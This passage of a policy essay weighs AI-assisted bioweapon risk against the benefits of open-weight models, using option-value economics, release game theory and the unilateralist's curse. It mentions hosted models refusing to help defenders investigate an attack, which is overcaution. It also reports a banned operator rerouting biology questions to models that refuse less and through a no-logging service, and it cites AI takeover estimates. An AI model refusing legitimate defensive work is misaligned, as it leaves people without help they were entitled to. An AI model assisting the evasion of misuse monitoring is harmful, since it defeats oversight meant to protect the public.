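Anthropic also examined 30 days of use linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes them all as potentially concerning, but Anthropic considered most of them ordinary civilian science. This kind of warning is easy to exaggerate or dismiss, since even a company that could often read its users' messages struggled to tell a threat from normal research, and this article made the findings sound more alarming than they were.

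AI companies can also easily lose track of users. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May, but the operator was back within days and then changed the software to send biology questions to models that refused less. Some of the traffic went through a service that kept no record of conversations, and Anthropic now argues that companies need to retain some data to detect misuse.

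If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own server, no filter would have flagged the grant application and the investigation would probably never have started. Anthropic describes a similar case outside biology. It banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it ran on local models.

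OpenAI has argued, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, giving a company time to notice a pattern. That seems reasonable for one person with one account. It is less reassuring when a reseller mixes the questions of a dozen customers, and it doesn't apply to a model that no company is monitoring.

An advocate of controlling materials first could answer that people who run a model privately still have to buy materials. If every DNA supplier reported suspicious orders, investigators might get a warning whichever model the customer had used, and a suspicious order is closer to a weapon than a suspicious question is. Investigators would still get no warning about anyone who could avoid regulated suppliers.

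Companies don't have to pass on the warnings they do receive. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for publishing its cases but noted that it did so voluntarily. The Belfer Center says the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reporting AI incidents.

Even proof that an attacker had used an open-weight model might not show which controls to tighten. Investigators would still have to judge whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without the model. Supporters of physical controls could be right to blame the supplier who sold the materials, as they would, and critics of open release could also be right to blame the developer.

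### Would a warning come before a disaster?

On the hopeful view, incompetent attackers will come first. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times with anthrax, and current models may not be good enough to help most people succeed where it failed. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios in August 2026 that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). If models improve gradually, some people will probably try too early and get caught.

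The chance of a warning before the first successful attack depends on how often attempts succeed and how often anyone notices the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of attempts succeed and that the authorities notice and understand 30 percent of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, 10 would succeed and 27 of the 90 failures would serve as warnings. If attempts happen one at a time, the chance of getting a warning before the first success is 27 out of 37, or about 73 percent.

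| Share of attempts that succeed | Share of failures that the authorities notice and understand | Chance of a warning before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 73% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |

Publishing a capable model could worsen both numbers. It might help more attempts succeed, and it would let people prepare without a company seeing their questions. Nobody knows the real figures, so the table can't show whether a warning is likely. It does show that a history of clumsy failures is weak evidence about attackers who have better help, because help that makes an attack more likely to succeed also prevents some of the failures that would have revealed it.

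The calculation also leaves out attacks that happen close together. The anthrax attacker posted the second set of letters five days after doctors confirmed the first case, which left officials almost no time to respond. Several groups with copies of the same model could start work in the same year without knowing about one another, and the first might attack when others were nearly ready.

News of a successful attack could also attract imitators. The anthrax letters set off a wave of hoaxes with harmless powder, which took up a great deal of the authorities' time. If an attacker had shown that a particular published model was good enough, imitators would know which one to use.

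Optimists have a stronger case that a near miss can change policy. The 1995 plague order hurt nobody, but it helped bring about a law on pathogen transfers within a year. In 2026, AI incidents seem to have revived the Trump administration's interest in biosecurity, though none of them was a biological attack. Officials may not need much more persuading. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought AI already increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years.

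But these warnings have moved the executive branch more than Congress, which still hasn't required private buyers to use suppliers that screen. The Oregon poisonings had even less effect. They made more people ill than any other biological attack in American history, but Congress passed no law on access to pathogens for more than a decade afterward.

The prospect of a fast medical response and quick attribution might deter a state, as RAND hopes. It would be less likely to deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose members wanted to start a world war. Quick attribution also looks unlikely, given that the investigation into the anthrax letters took seven years.

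Governments can sometimes act within hours when an emergency is obvious. American officials closed the country's airspace on the morning of the 11 September 2001 attacks. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off everyone's access to two models with a letter to Anthropic, without any new law. In principle, an emergency order could stop DNA suppliers from shipping just as quickly.

A country in the middle of an epidemic needs synthetic DNA. Standard laboratory tests for a virus use short pieces of this DNA, and so do scientists developing vaccines. Stopping every order would slow the response to the outbreak, so officials would have to separate hospitals and vaccine makers from other customers. If suppliers were already checking their customers, separating them might take a day. If they weren't, the government would have to set up a screening system during the epidemic or let suppliers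 keep shipping to unchecked customers.

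## What does the theory of irreversible choices say about waiting?

Critics of open release say that a developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly about forests and pollution, and have worked out how to value the ability to decide later. That value can be large enough to make a release that looks worthwhile a mistake. But it depends on learning something useful before the next chance to decide, and even a large value doesn't always make waiting right.

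### Building on wild land

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the term "quasi-option value". *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Claude Henry, 1974) addressed the same problem and used the term "option value".

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give a clear version of the argument in *Option Value*. A planner can build on a tract of wild land now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Building is permanent. The planner knows what building is worth today but not what the wild land will be worth later, because a plant that grows there might turn out to be valuable.

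If the planner leaves the land alone and learns the truth in time, the second decision can follow whatever the truth turns out to be. If the planner learns nothing, the second decision has to follow the averages:

Holding back with learning = A + E[max(W, B)]

Holding back without learning = A + max(E[W], E[B])

A is the value of the untouched land in the first period. W and B are the land's values in the second period if it stays wild or if someone builds on it, respectively, and E is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Quasi-option value is the first line minus the second. It can't be negative, because a planner who knows the truth can always make the same choice as an uninformed planner.

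Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild relative of maize that grows in a remote part of Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce maize that regrows every year, but only if the land stays wild. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits of building at $3.111 billion and those of preservation at $763 million. The quasi-option value came to $328 million, so the planner should build at once only if building's immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would build for any immediate advantage.

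### An invented release decision

The same arithmetic applies to publishing weights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that openness is worth 10 in each of two periods and that there is a 10 percent chance the model is dangerous. If it is, having its weights in circulation in period two causes a loss of 150, whether the developer published them then or earlier. Everyone finds out after period one whether the model is dangerous.

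| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) | 5 |
| Never publish | No benefit and no harm | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | The better of 0 and 10 − 15 | 0 |

Quasi-option value is the third result minus the fourth, or 9. A developer who ignored the prospect of learning would value publishing at 5 and waiting at 0, and so would publish. Taking that prospect into account raises the value of waiting to 9, so the developer would wait instead.

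Waiting gives up a certain benefit of 10, because the public goes without the model in period one. In return, there is a 10 percent chance of avoiding a net loss of 140 in period two (150 in harm, less 10 in benefits), which is worth 14 on average. Waiting is therefore better by 4.

If the developer could recall the weights, it should publish at once. It would gain 10 in period one and, if the model proved safe, another 10 in period two, for an expected total of 19. A company that can switch off its closed model is in roughly this position. Being unable to recall the weights cuts the expected value of publishing now from 19 to 5.

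A materials-first advocate could accept this reasoning but dispute the cost of 150. If a government that learned of the danger could tighten DNA screening in time to bring that cost below 110, publishing now would again be the better choice. Later controls would therefore have to reduce the cost by just over a quarter to justify an early release, and they would have to arrive before the harm. The calculation also leaves out rival releases, evidence that comes only from people using the weights, and most of the costs of withholding, which the next section adds.

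### A large option value can still lose

In an earlier paper, Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of waiting can be. Changing the chance of danger in the invented example shows the difference:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait and learn | Wait, but learn nothing | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
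|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 9.8 | 7 | 2.8 | Publish now |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 | Publish now |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Wait |
| 20% | −10 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Wait |

If the chance of danger is 5 percent, the ability to learn is worth 7 to a developer who holds back, but the developer should still publish. Waiting becomes better once the chance passes about 7 percent. Above about 13 percent, publishing now does more harm than good on average, so even a developer who expected to learn nothing would hold back. Quasi-option value therefore changes the decision only when the chance of danger is between about 7 and 13 percent.

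Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. In their account, irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which people then weigh against its costs as usual. A critic who objects to open release because nobody can recall the weights therefore also needs some estimate of the danger and of what openness is worth.

Analysts can also count the value of learning twice. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a correction for analysts who have left learning out, similar to a tax on the irreversible choice. In the 10 percent case, the analyst who compared 5 with 0 should subtract 9 from the value of publication, which gives −4 and correctly favors waiting. But an analyst who has already given waiting its full value of 9 has counted the learning and shouldn't add anything more for flexibility.

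### Risk aversion, precaution and real options

The example assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that a 10 percent chance of losing 150 is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 15. Waiting is still the better choice. A risk-averse developer would give the possible loss more weight and so would have an additional reason to wait.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, warns that "option value" is also the name of an older concept. Unlike the option value of waiting, the older one comes from risk aversion, involves no learning over time, and can be negative. When an argument about AI uses the term, it helps to check which one the writer means.

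The term has a third meaning in business. Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) treats an investment opportunity as a "real option", by analogy with a financial option, which lets an investor buy a share later at a fixed price. For example, a company can build a factory today or wait a year to see whether the price of its product goes up. In Fisher's account, the option is worth the difference between what the company can expect to earn if it may postpone the decision and what it can expect to earn if it must decide now.

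By that measure, the option in the invented example is worth 4, because a developer who may postpone can expect 9 and one who must decide today can expect 5. Quasi-option value is 9 because it assumes the developer holds back and measures only what learning adds. Fisher argues that the two measures are formally equivalent, but by his own equations they agree only when the developer would have held back even without learning. In the 20 percent row, both measures equal 8. In the 5 percent row, the option to postpone is worth nothing because the developer wouldn't use it.

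The budget for tests should be based on the smaller figure. A developer who spent 6 to find out whether the model was dangerous would end up with 3, when publishing at once was worth 5. A decision-maker should be willing to pay up to the ordinary value of information, and Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper makes the general point that quasi-option value is always at least as large as that.

Quasi-option value is also narrower than the precautionary principle, which says roughly that governments needn't wait for proof before acting against a serious threat. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), divides that principle into two rules. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. This rule applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to regulation. If the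 harm could be catastrophic, Sunstein thinks regulators should also take special precautions against the worst case, and this second rule doesn't depend on their learning more later.

### What if waiting teaches nothing?

OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. People arguing over open weights often discuss the first two, but the third is just as necessary. If nobody learns more about the model during period one, waiting in the invented example is worth 0, and the developer has given up a release worth 5.

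Evidence is usually informative but imperfect. Suppose the developer spends period one on a test that never flags a safe model but misses half of all dangerous ones. The model has a 90 percent chance of being safe and passing, and a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and passing. Waiting and then publishing the model only if it passes is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.05 × 140), or 2, which is less than publishing immediately is worth.

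| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | Wait |
| 80% | 6.2 | Wait |
| 50% | 2 | Publish now |
| 30% | 0 | Publish now |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the test catches at least about 71 percent of dangerous models. If it catches fewer than about 36 percent, it has no value, because the developer would withhold the model in period two whatever the result, since even a model that passed would be too risky to publish.

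Information matters to a first decision only if it could change the second. The economist Larry Epstein (1980) also shows this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, using a problem about paving farmland. If two pieces of news would both lead the planner to pave nothing more, being able to tell them apart doesn't affect how much to pave today.

Critics of open release should therefore be able to say what evidence they are waiting for and which results would lead them to publish. Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to settle whether AI helped novices, so a developer that had withheld a model until the results came out would have learned little about its main question. If David Krueger is right that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety, a test that finds no danger may not be enough to justify publication. A developer in that position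 is choosing never to publish, and should compare that choice with publishing now.

### Choices of more or less

Epstein proves that in an all-or-nothing choice, where one option is permanent and the other leaves both open, the prospect of more information can only strengthen the case for the flexible option. He calls this trivial and spends most of his paper on choices of degree, where the result can fail.

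One of his examples is a person who divides their wealth among three periods. They invest whatever they don't spend, and before the second decision they get some news about how well the investment will do. The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much they save at first. It gives them a reason to save more, so that they have more money to use when the news comes, but it also makes them better off in later periods, so they can spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on a standard measure of risk aversion. People save more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

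Money for biological defence raises a similar question. If a government expects to know much more about AI-assisted threats next year, the theory alone doesn't determine whether it would hold back more of its budget, to spend where the danger turns out to be, or less, because well-aimed spending will achieve more per dollar.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a comparable condition for products that may turn out to be harmful. Expected scientific progress is a reason to cut consumption early only if people's "prudence", a technical measure of how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. They call the conditions for this quite restrictive but plausible.

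These results don't overturn the case for caution in general. In Epstein's farmland problem, where the choice is also a matter of degree, the planner always paves less when better information is coming. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) concludes that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. That preference fails to hold when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) also finds that some of its conclusions need changing when the choice is no longer all or nothing.

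Publishing a particular set of weights is close to all or nothing, so the simple result applies fairly well to it. The result applies less well when a developer is choosing among a small model, a filtered one and the full version, or when a government is deciding how strict a rule should be.

### Prevention can be permanent too

Waiting has been the flexible choice in the cases so far, but people can also regret money they spent on prevention. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines this tension for pollution that builds up over time. A society that is still learning might pollute less today in case the damage proves permanent, but it might equally delay buying pollution controls in case they turn out to be a waste.

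In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998 working paper, published as an article in 2000), Pindyck finds that the second consideration can dominate. He asks when a government should adopt a policy to cut emissions if it can't recover the policy's cost. In his calculations, greater uncertainty always leads to more delay. For a pollutant that never breaks down, the government should act when 6.74 million tons have accumulated if uncertainty is at one level, and when 16.21 million tons have accumulated if uncertainty is four times as great.

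This result is surprising for damage that never goes away. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, whereas a short delay adds only a little more pollution. He admits that treating all of the cost as unrecoverable may be extreme. Saphores and Carr reach a different conclusion about a similar decision. They find no simple rule when uncertainty is small, and say that society should curb emissions immediately when uncertainty is large enough.

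Pindyck's reasoning points towards waiting to release open weights, because publication is the single large commitment and holding back for another month only delays openness by a month. Physical controls look more like his emissions policy, since each month without a rule on benchtop synthesizers adds a few more unscreened machines. Taken alone, that would be an argument for delaying the rule until the danger is clearer, but it seems a weak one. Much of the cost of screening is the pay of the people who review orders, which suppliers could stop paying if the government dropped the rule. A licensing system for AI models would be harder to abandon because it would involve a new agency and years of legal work.

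### Which losses deserve extra weight?

Sunstein (2010) points out in a later article, *Irreversibility*, that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. The 10 that the public loses in period one of the invented example is gone for good. If an open model would have helped a laboratory find a treatment a year sooner, the deaths of patients during that year are also permanent. Materials-first advocates can therefore fairly object when critics treat publication as the only irreversible choice.

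Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible." The first is a loss of flexibility, which quasi-option value measures. In this sense, publishing and withholding differ because a developer who withholds can still publish later. The second is a loss that is different in kind from ordinary losses, so that nothing could make up for it. Many people would see a deadly epidemic this way, and might say the same of the deaths of patients who were waiting.

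Quasi-option value does not cover the second meaning. The example puts an epidemic and a year of openness on one scale, and the answer depends on the numbers chosen. At a 5 percent chance of danger, publishing is the better choice, but waiting would be better if the value assigned to the harm were above 210 instead of 150. Anyone who would refuse to publish at 5 percent regardless of how good the available tests were is relying on the weight they give to catastrophe. That may well be a sound reason, but it is different from the argument for keeping a choice open, because it would apply even if nobody expected to learn anything.

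## When is waiting worth it if others may release?

The developer in the last section's example had no rivals, and no government stepped in to limit the harm. In practice, another company may publish an equally good model while the developer waits, and officials may tighten physical controls in time to prevent some of the harm. Both possibilities weaken the case for waiting, by an amount that depends mainly on how bad the harm could be.

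### Adding a rival and a government

The numbers are the same as before. Openness is worth 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model in circulation in period two causes a loss of 150, so the expected loss from having the model in circulation then is 15. After period one, everyone learns whether the model is dangerous.

Let q be the chance that another developer publishes an equally capable model during period one. That model's benefits and harm would both arrive in period two. Let x be the chance that governments tighten physical controls in time, multiplied by the share of the harm those controls stop. For example, if timely controls are 50 percent likely and would stop 40 percent of the harm, x is 0.2. The average loss from a release is 15(1 − x).

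A developer that publishes at once gets the benefits of both periods and accepts the loss, whatever its rivals do:

Publish now = 20 − 15(1 − x)

If it waits and no rival publishes, it learns the truth and releases only a safe model, which is worth 9. If a rival does publish, the public gets one period of benefits and the whole average loss:

Wait = 9(1 − q) + q[10 − 15(1 − x)]

Waiting is better when the second value is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

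15(1 − x)(1 − q) + q > 11

The 11 is the public's average loss from waiting when no rival publishes. The public loses 10 in period one and an average of 1 in period two, because there is a 10 percent chance that the model proves dangerous and the public goes without its benefits then too. The lone q appears because the public doesn't lose that 1 if a rival publishes. The rest of the left side is the harm that waiting can still prevent.

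If controls won't improve (x = 0), waiting is better only when the chance of a rival release (q) is below about 0.29. If there are no rivals (q = 0), waiting is better only when x is below about 0.27. A developer that sees a one-in-three chance of a rival release should therefore publish first, which seems to support the case for openness.

But if the harm from a dangerous model is 1,500 instead of 150, both limits rise to about 0.93. The table shows how likely a rival release has to be before publishing at once becomes the better choice:

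| Harm if the model is dangerous | x = 0 | x = 0.2 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 29% | 9% | Publish even with no rival | Publish even with no rival |
| 500 | 80% | 74% | 58% | Publish even with no rival |
| 1,500 | 93% | 92% | 86% | 66% |

Two people can accept the same formula and reach opposite conclusions about what to do because one is thinking of a local attack and the other of a pandemic. At a harm of 1,500, the prospect of learning more hardly affects the decision. A developer that expected to learn nothing would still withhold the model unless a rival release was about 93 percent likely.

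The value of q also depends on how long a period lasts. Open-weight models were mostly two to seven months behind closed ones in 2026, so a rival release is unlikely within a month of a leading model's launch and very likely within a year. A developer that withholds a model to wait for evidence therefore needs that evidence within weeks or a few months.

### What does a delay buy by itself?

Waiting prevents misuse for as long as the model stays out of circulation. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts no harm from a dangerous model until period two, so a delay that ends with a rival's release appears to achieve nothing.

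Suppose strong physical controls are 24 months away, and a dangerous model, once released, is equally likely to cause a disaster in each month until then. If the developer publishes today, people are exposed for 24 months. If withholding the model delays release by four months, they are exposed for 20, which cuts the risk by a sixth. If suppliers and officials also use the delay to get the controls in place two months sooner, the exposure falls to 18 months and the risk falls by a quarter. If strong controls never arrive, withholding only postpones the danger by four months.

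The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that highly capable AI would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic. If all of that came from open-weight models, a four-month delay would avoid 0.4 percentage points. That means 400 fewer expected deaths for an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, and 40,000 fewer for one that killed 10 million. The public would have to use slightly older open-weight models for those four months. The delay seems worthwhile if the experts are anywhere near right, but not if the model adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

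### Racing and holding back

Treating q as a fixed number ignores how developers watch one another and how each one's decision affects what the others do. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes the same weakness in models of business investment, where treating a competitor's arrival as a random event gives a firm a reason to invest earlier but doesn't explain why competitors enter.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) considers two firms that can each start an irreversible research project, but only one can win the patent. If the first firm to invest took everything, each would try to invest just before the other, so both would be ready to invest as soon as the project looked barely profitable. The option to wait would then be worth nothing. Later work found that competition could also drastically reduce the value of waiting for companies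 that add capacity over time.

But in Weeds's model the firm that invests first may still lose, because discovery is partly luck. Its investment also gives the other firm less reason to wait. A firm that foresees this may delay investing to avoid starting a race. Under some conditions, both firms therefore wait longer than a firm with no competitor would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away near the end.

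AI developers could follow either pattern. Programmers tend to build on whichever model is best when they start a project, as the many derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen suggest, which rewards early release. If every release quickly led to three more, the reward would be smaller and companies might prefer to hold back. The frequent open-weight releases of 2026 look more like a race.

A company also has a private reason to hurry, which the formula leaves out. Suppose it would lose 3 in future business if a rival published first. It would then publish once q passed about 0.24, even though, on the example's numbers, the public interest would justify waiting until q reached 0.29.

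Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers care only about the public, and there is no prospect of better controls. If each expects the other to wait, both wait, and the expected result is 9. If each is convinced the other will publish, both publish, and the result is 5. In the second case, "someone will release it anyway" may be accurate, but partly because the developers believe it.

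### When the most optimistic developer decides

The problem remains even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for the public, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each has to estimate the action's net benefit. If each acts on their own estimate, the action goes ahead as soon as one person thinks it worthwhile. The person with the highest estimate therefore decides, and that estimate is probably too high.

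In the model, nobody is biased or selfish, and each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful. One person acting alone goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 percent with four people and about 82 percent with ten.

One remedy is for each person to be more cautious than their own estimate suggests. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true value of acting is equally likely to be good or bad and varies about as much as people's errors in estimating it, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four should require an estimate of 1. A developer that is the only one of four to think a release is safe should take the others' reluctance as evidence that it may be wrong.

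The model fits AI companies imperfectly. They compete for money, and their errors are probably not independent because they use many of the same tests. Shared tests would make it less likely that a single company badly misjudges a danger, but more likely that all of them miss the same one.

One confident person can do a lot of damage. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and became a major pest, and nobody could undo Austin's decision.

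Coordination can reduce q directly. In the invented example with no improvement in controls, waiting is worth 9 − 14q. If q is 0.4, waiting is worth 3.4 and publishing is worth 5, so the developer should publish. If an agreement cuts q to 0.1, waiting is worth 7.6 and is the better choice. The agreement doesn't have to be perfect or include every company to be useful.

A large group of American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. It lasted longer than the delay that withholding a leading AI model usually gains. But the scientists worked in one research community, whereas the main publishers of open-weight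 models are companies competing for customers under the laws of different countries.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among those able to act. Where a vote is impractical, each person could estimate how it would turn out and act on that estimate. It isn't obvious who should vote, since a vote among model developers would exclude nearly everyone an epidemic might kill. Requiring unanimous approval would let the most pessimistic participant decide. If any one of ten governments could block a release, the public would probably lose some useful and fairly safe models.

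Another objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a general rule of deferring to others might not have made the past better, since much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Leaking a document and causing a pandemic also differ in how much harm a mistake can do, so a good record for whistleblowers is weak evidence about releasing dangerous model weights.

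### What does the public lose in the meantime?

The value of openness has so far been an arbitrary 10. Openness is valuable partly because published models allow independent research, and Casper and colleagues also credit open weights with spreading power more widely.

It isn't clear that this research needs the newest and largest models. In an online discussion in 2025, one participant found little sign that safety researchers had used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The researchers mostly used much smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If that is still true, withholding only the largest models would hinder little safety research. Another participant expected researchers to move to somewhat bigger models, and better software could speed that up.

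Withholding weights also hinders defenders. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its systems, and a filter that blocks questions about viruses could similarly hinder a vaccine researcher. A closed developer can give approved researchers an unfiltered version, but someone at a small institute may wait a long time for approval, and the developer can later withdraw access.

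The 2025 discussion began with an essay by an AI safety researcher who slightly favored openness despite a high estimate of its danger. The researcher guessed that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if they were kept closed and well guarded. Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, which the researcher says killed about 30 million people. One extra pandemic of that size every 300 years would produce the same average.

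The author valued the yearly damage at between $100 billion and $1 trillion and doubted that the ordinary benefits of openness were that large. The risk that AI systems will take control away from humans changed the result. The author put this risk at roughly 30 percent and thought open models would reduce it by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. The author still called such releases "a large tax in blood" and didn't campaign for them, but advised people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against them either.

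The author expected advanced AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. By the author's estimate, ten years of open models would lead to a million deaths, so they would be worth it if they reduced the deaths from advanced AI by one part in 1,600. But nobody can measure such a small effect, or be sure that open models reduce the risk of a takeover. The author acknowledges that they might increase it by helping researchers outside the AI companies make AI more capable in general.

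The essay also gives reasons to prefer a closed model in some circumstances. Openness would benefit safety research much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. The author thought openness would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research and, with less certainty, once they could significantly speed up the development of biological weapons. Even before models reached those levels, the author wanted developers to remove virology from the training data and push for better DNA screening.

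### Can waiting be hard to reverse too?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions may move risks around instead of reducing them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is particularly concerned about countries that can't train their own leading models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. Without open weights, a university or ministry elsewhere may have to send its data to a foreign company and accept that company's rules.

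Dependence on one provider can last because switching is expensive once a health service has built its software around that provider and trained its staff to use the software. The provider can also use the income to extend its lead. A four-month delay is unlikely to create such lasting dependence, but withholding every leading model for years might.

The calculation should include any permanent loss from concentrated power. With no rivals and no improvement in controls, waiting is better than publishing by 4 in the original example, so a loss greater than 4 would reverse the decision. If the possible harm is 1,500, waiting is better by 139, and the loss would have to exceed 139 to do so.

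Gomes also expects people to work around restrictions. In a survey the essay cites, 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This shows that workers will ignore a rule when a convenient tool is available, but they can't download a new model that nobody has published. The point is more worrying as an argument about q, because if one country stops its companies from publishing models, foreign developers have more customers to gain by publishing theirs.

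Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities or specific threats, and objects mainly to restricting models without offering a supervised alternative. A critic of open release who wants to withhold only models with dangerous biological abilities could agree with most of the essay.

### What can release teach that restricted access can't?

People may learn some things about a technology only by using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is harmful. Wider use makes any harm more likely to show. If the regulator can reverse adoption, the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt faster, sometimes even at an expected short-term loss.

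Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead find that society should adopt such technologies gradually. Gans traces the disagreement to an assumption about learning. In their model, society learns as time passes, however much or little people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares how each kind of learning changes the best speed of adoption:

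| Source of evidence | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world use | Adopt faster | An optimist slows down; a pessimist may adopt a little, in order to learn |
| Laboratory study over time | No change | An optimist slows down; a pessimist's choice stays the same |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning anything more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

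The first row doesn't justify publishing weights to find out what happens, because a developer can learn from real-world use by millions of people through a closed service and still withdraw it. The pessimist's cautious trial requires limited adoption, which a developer can achieve by restricting access but not by posting the weights for everyone. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

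Gans was also thinking mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, where society can usually observe some harm and respond. With a contagious disease, the first clear evidence of harm may be an epidemic.

Release does reveal some things that a closed service can't. Thousands of outsiders may find flaws that the developer's staff missed, connect the model to unexpected tools, or show that a cheap modification makes it far more capable. A developer can learn part of this before release by letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer preparing for an open release would usually not restrict the data customers use for fine-tuning at this stage, so that it could observe realistic misuse.

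Publishing a model reveals much less about misuse itself, because people who run it privately leave no record with the developer. In Gans's model, if everyone adopts a harmful technology, the harm is certain to show by the end of the first period. For a published biology model, a year without a recognisable warning would be weaker evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a 30 percent chance that a dangerous model would produce such a warning in its first year. After a year without one, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 7 percent.

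But restricted access has to be quite informative to justify waiting. In the original example, the evidence gathered in period one had to identify at least 71 percent of dangerous models. A 20 percent chance that a rival will publish in the meantime raises that threshold to 89 percent. Developers who want to rely on closed testing therefore need much better tests than they have shown so far, unless they think the possible harm is much greater than 150.

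Whether waiting is worth it also depends on who can act on what is learned from a release. The developer can't withdraw the weights, but it can withhold the next model, and DNA suppliers can change what they screen for. Gans finds that spending money on limiting harm can reduce the need to learn about it first, which is close to the materials-first position. If suppliers could block a newly discovered route to a weapon within days, releasing a model and watching what happened would be much easier to defend.

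## Which release and control rules keep the choice open?

A developer can let people use a model, and even train it further, long before anyone can download the weights. Several recent proposals set rules for these partial forms of access, so that a developer gives up control one step at a time and can stop before releasing the weights. Governments can also prepare by giving officials powers over biological supplies before they need to use those powers.

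### Opening a model in stages

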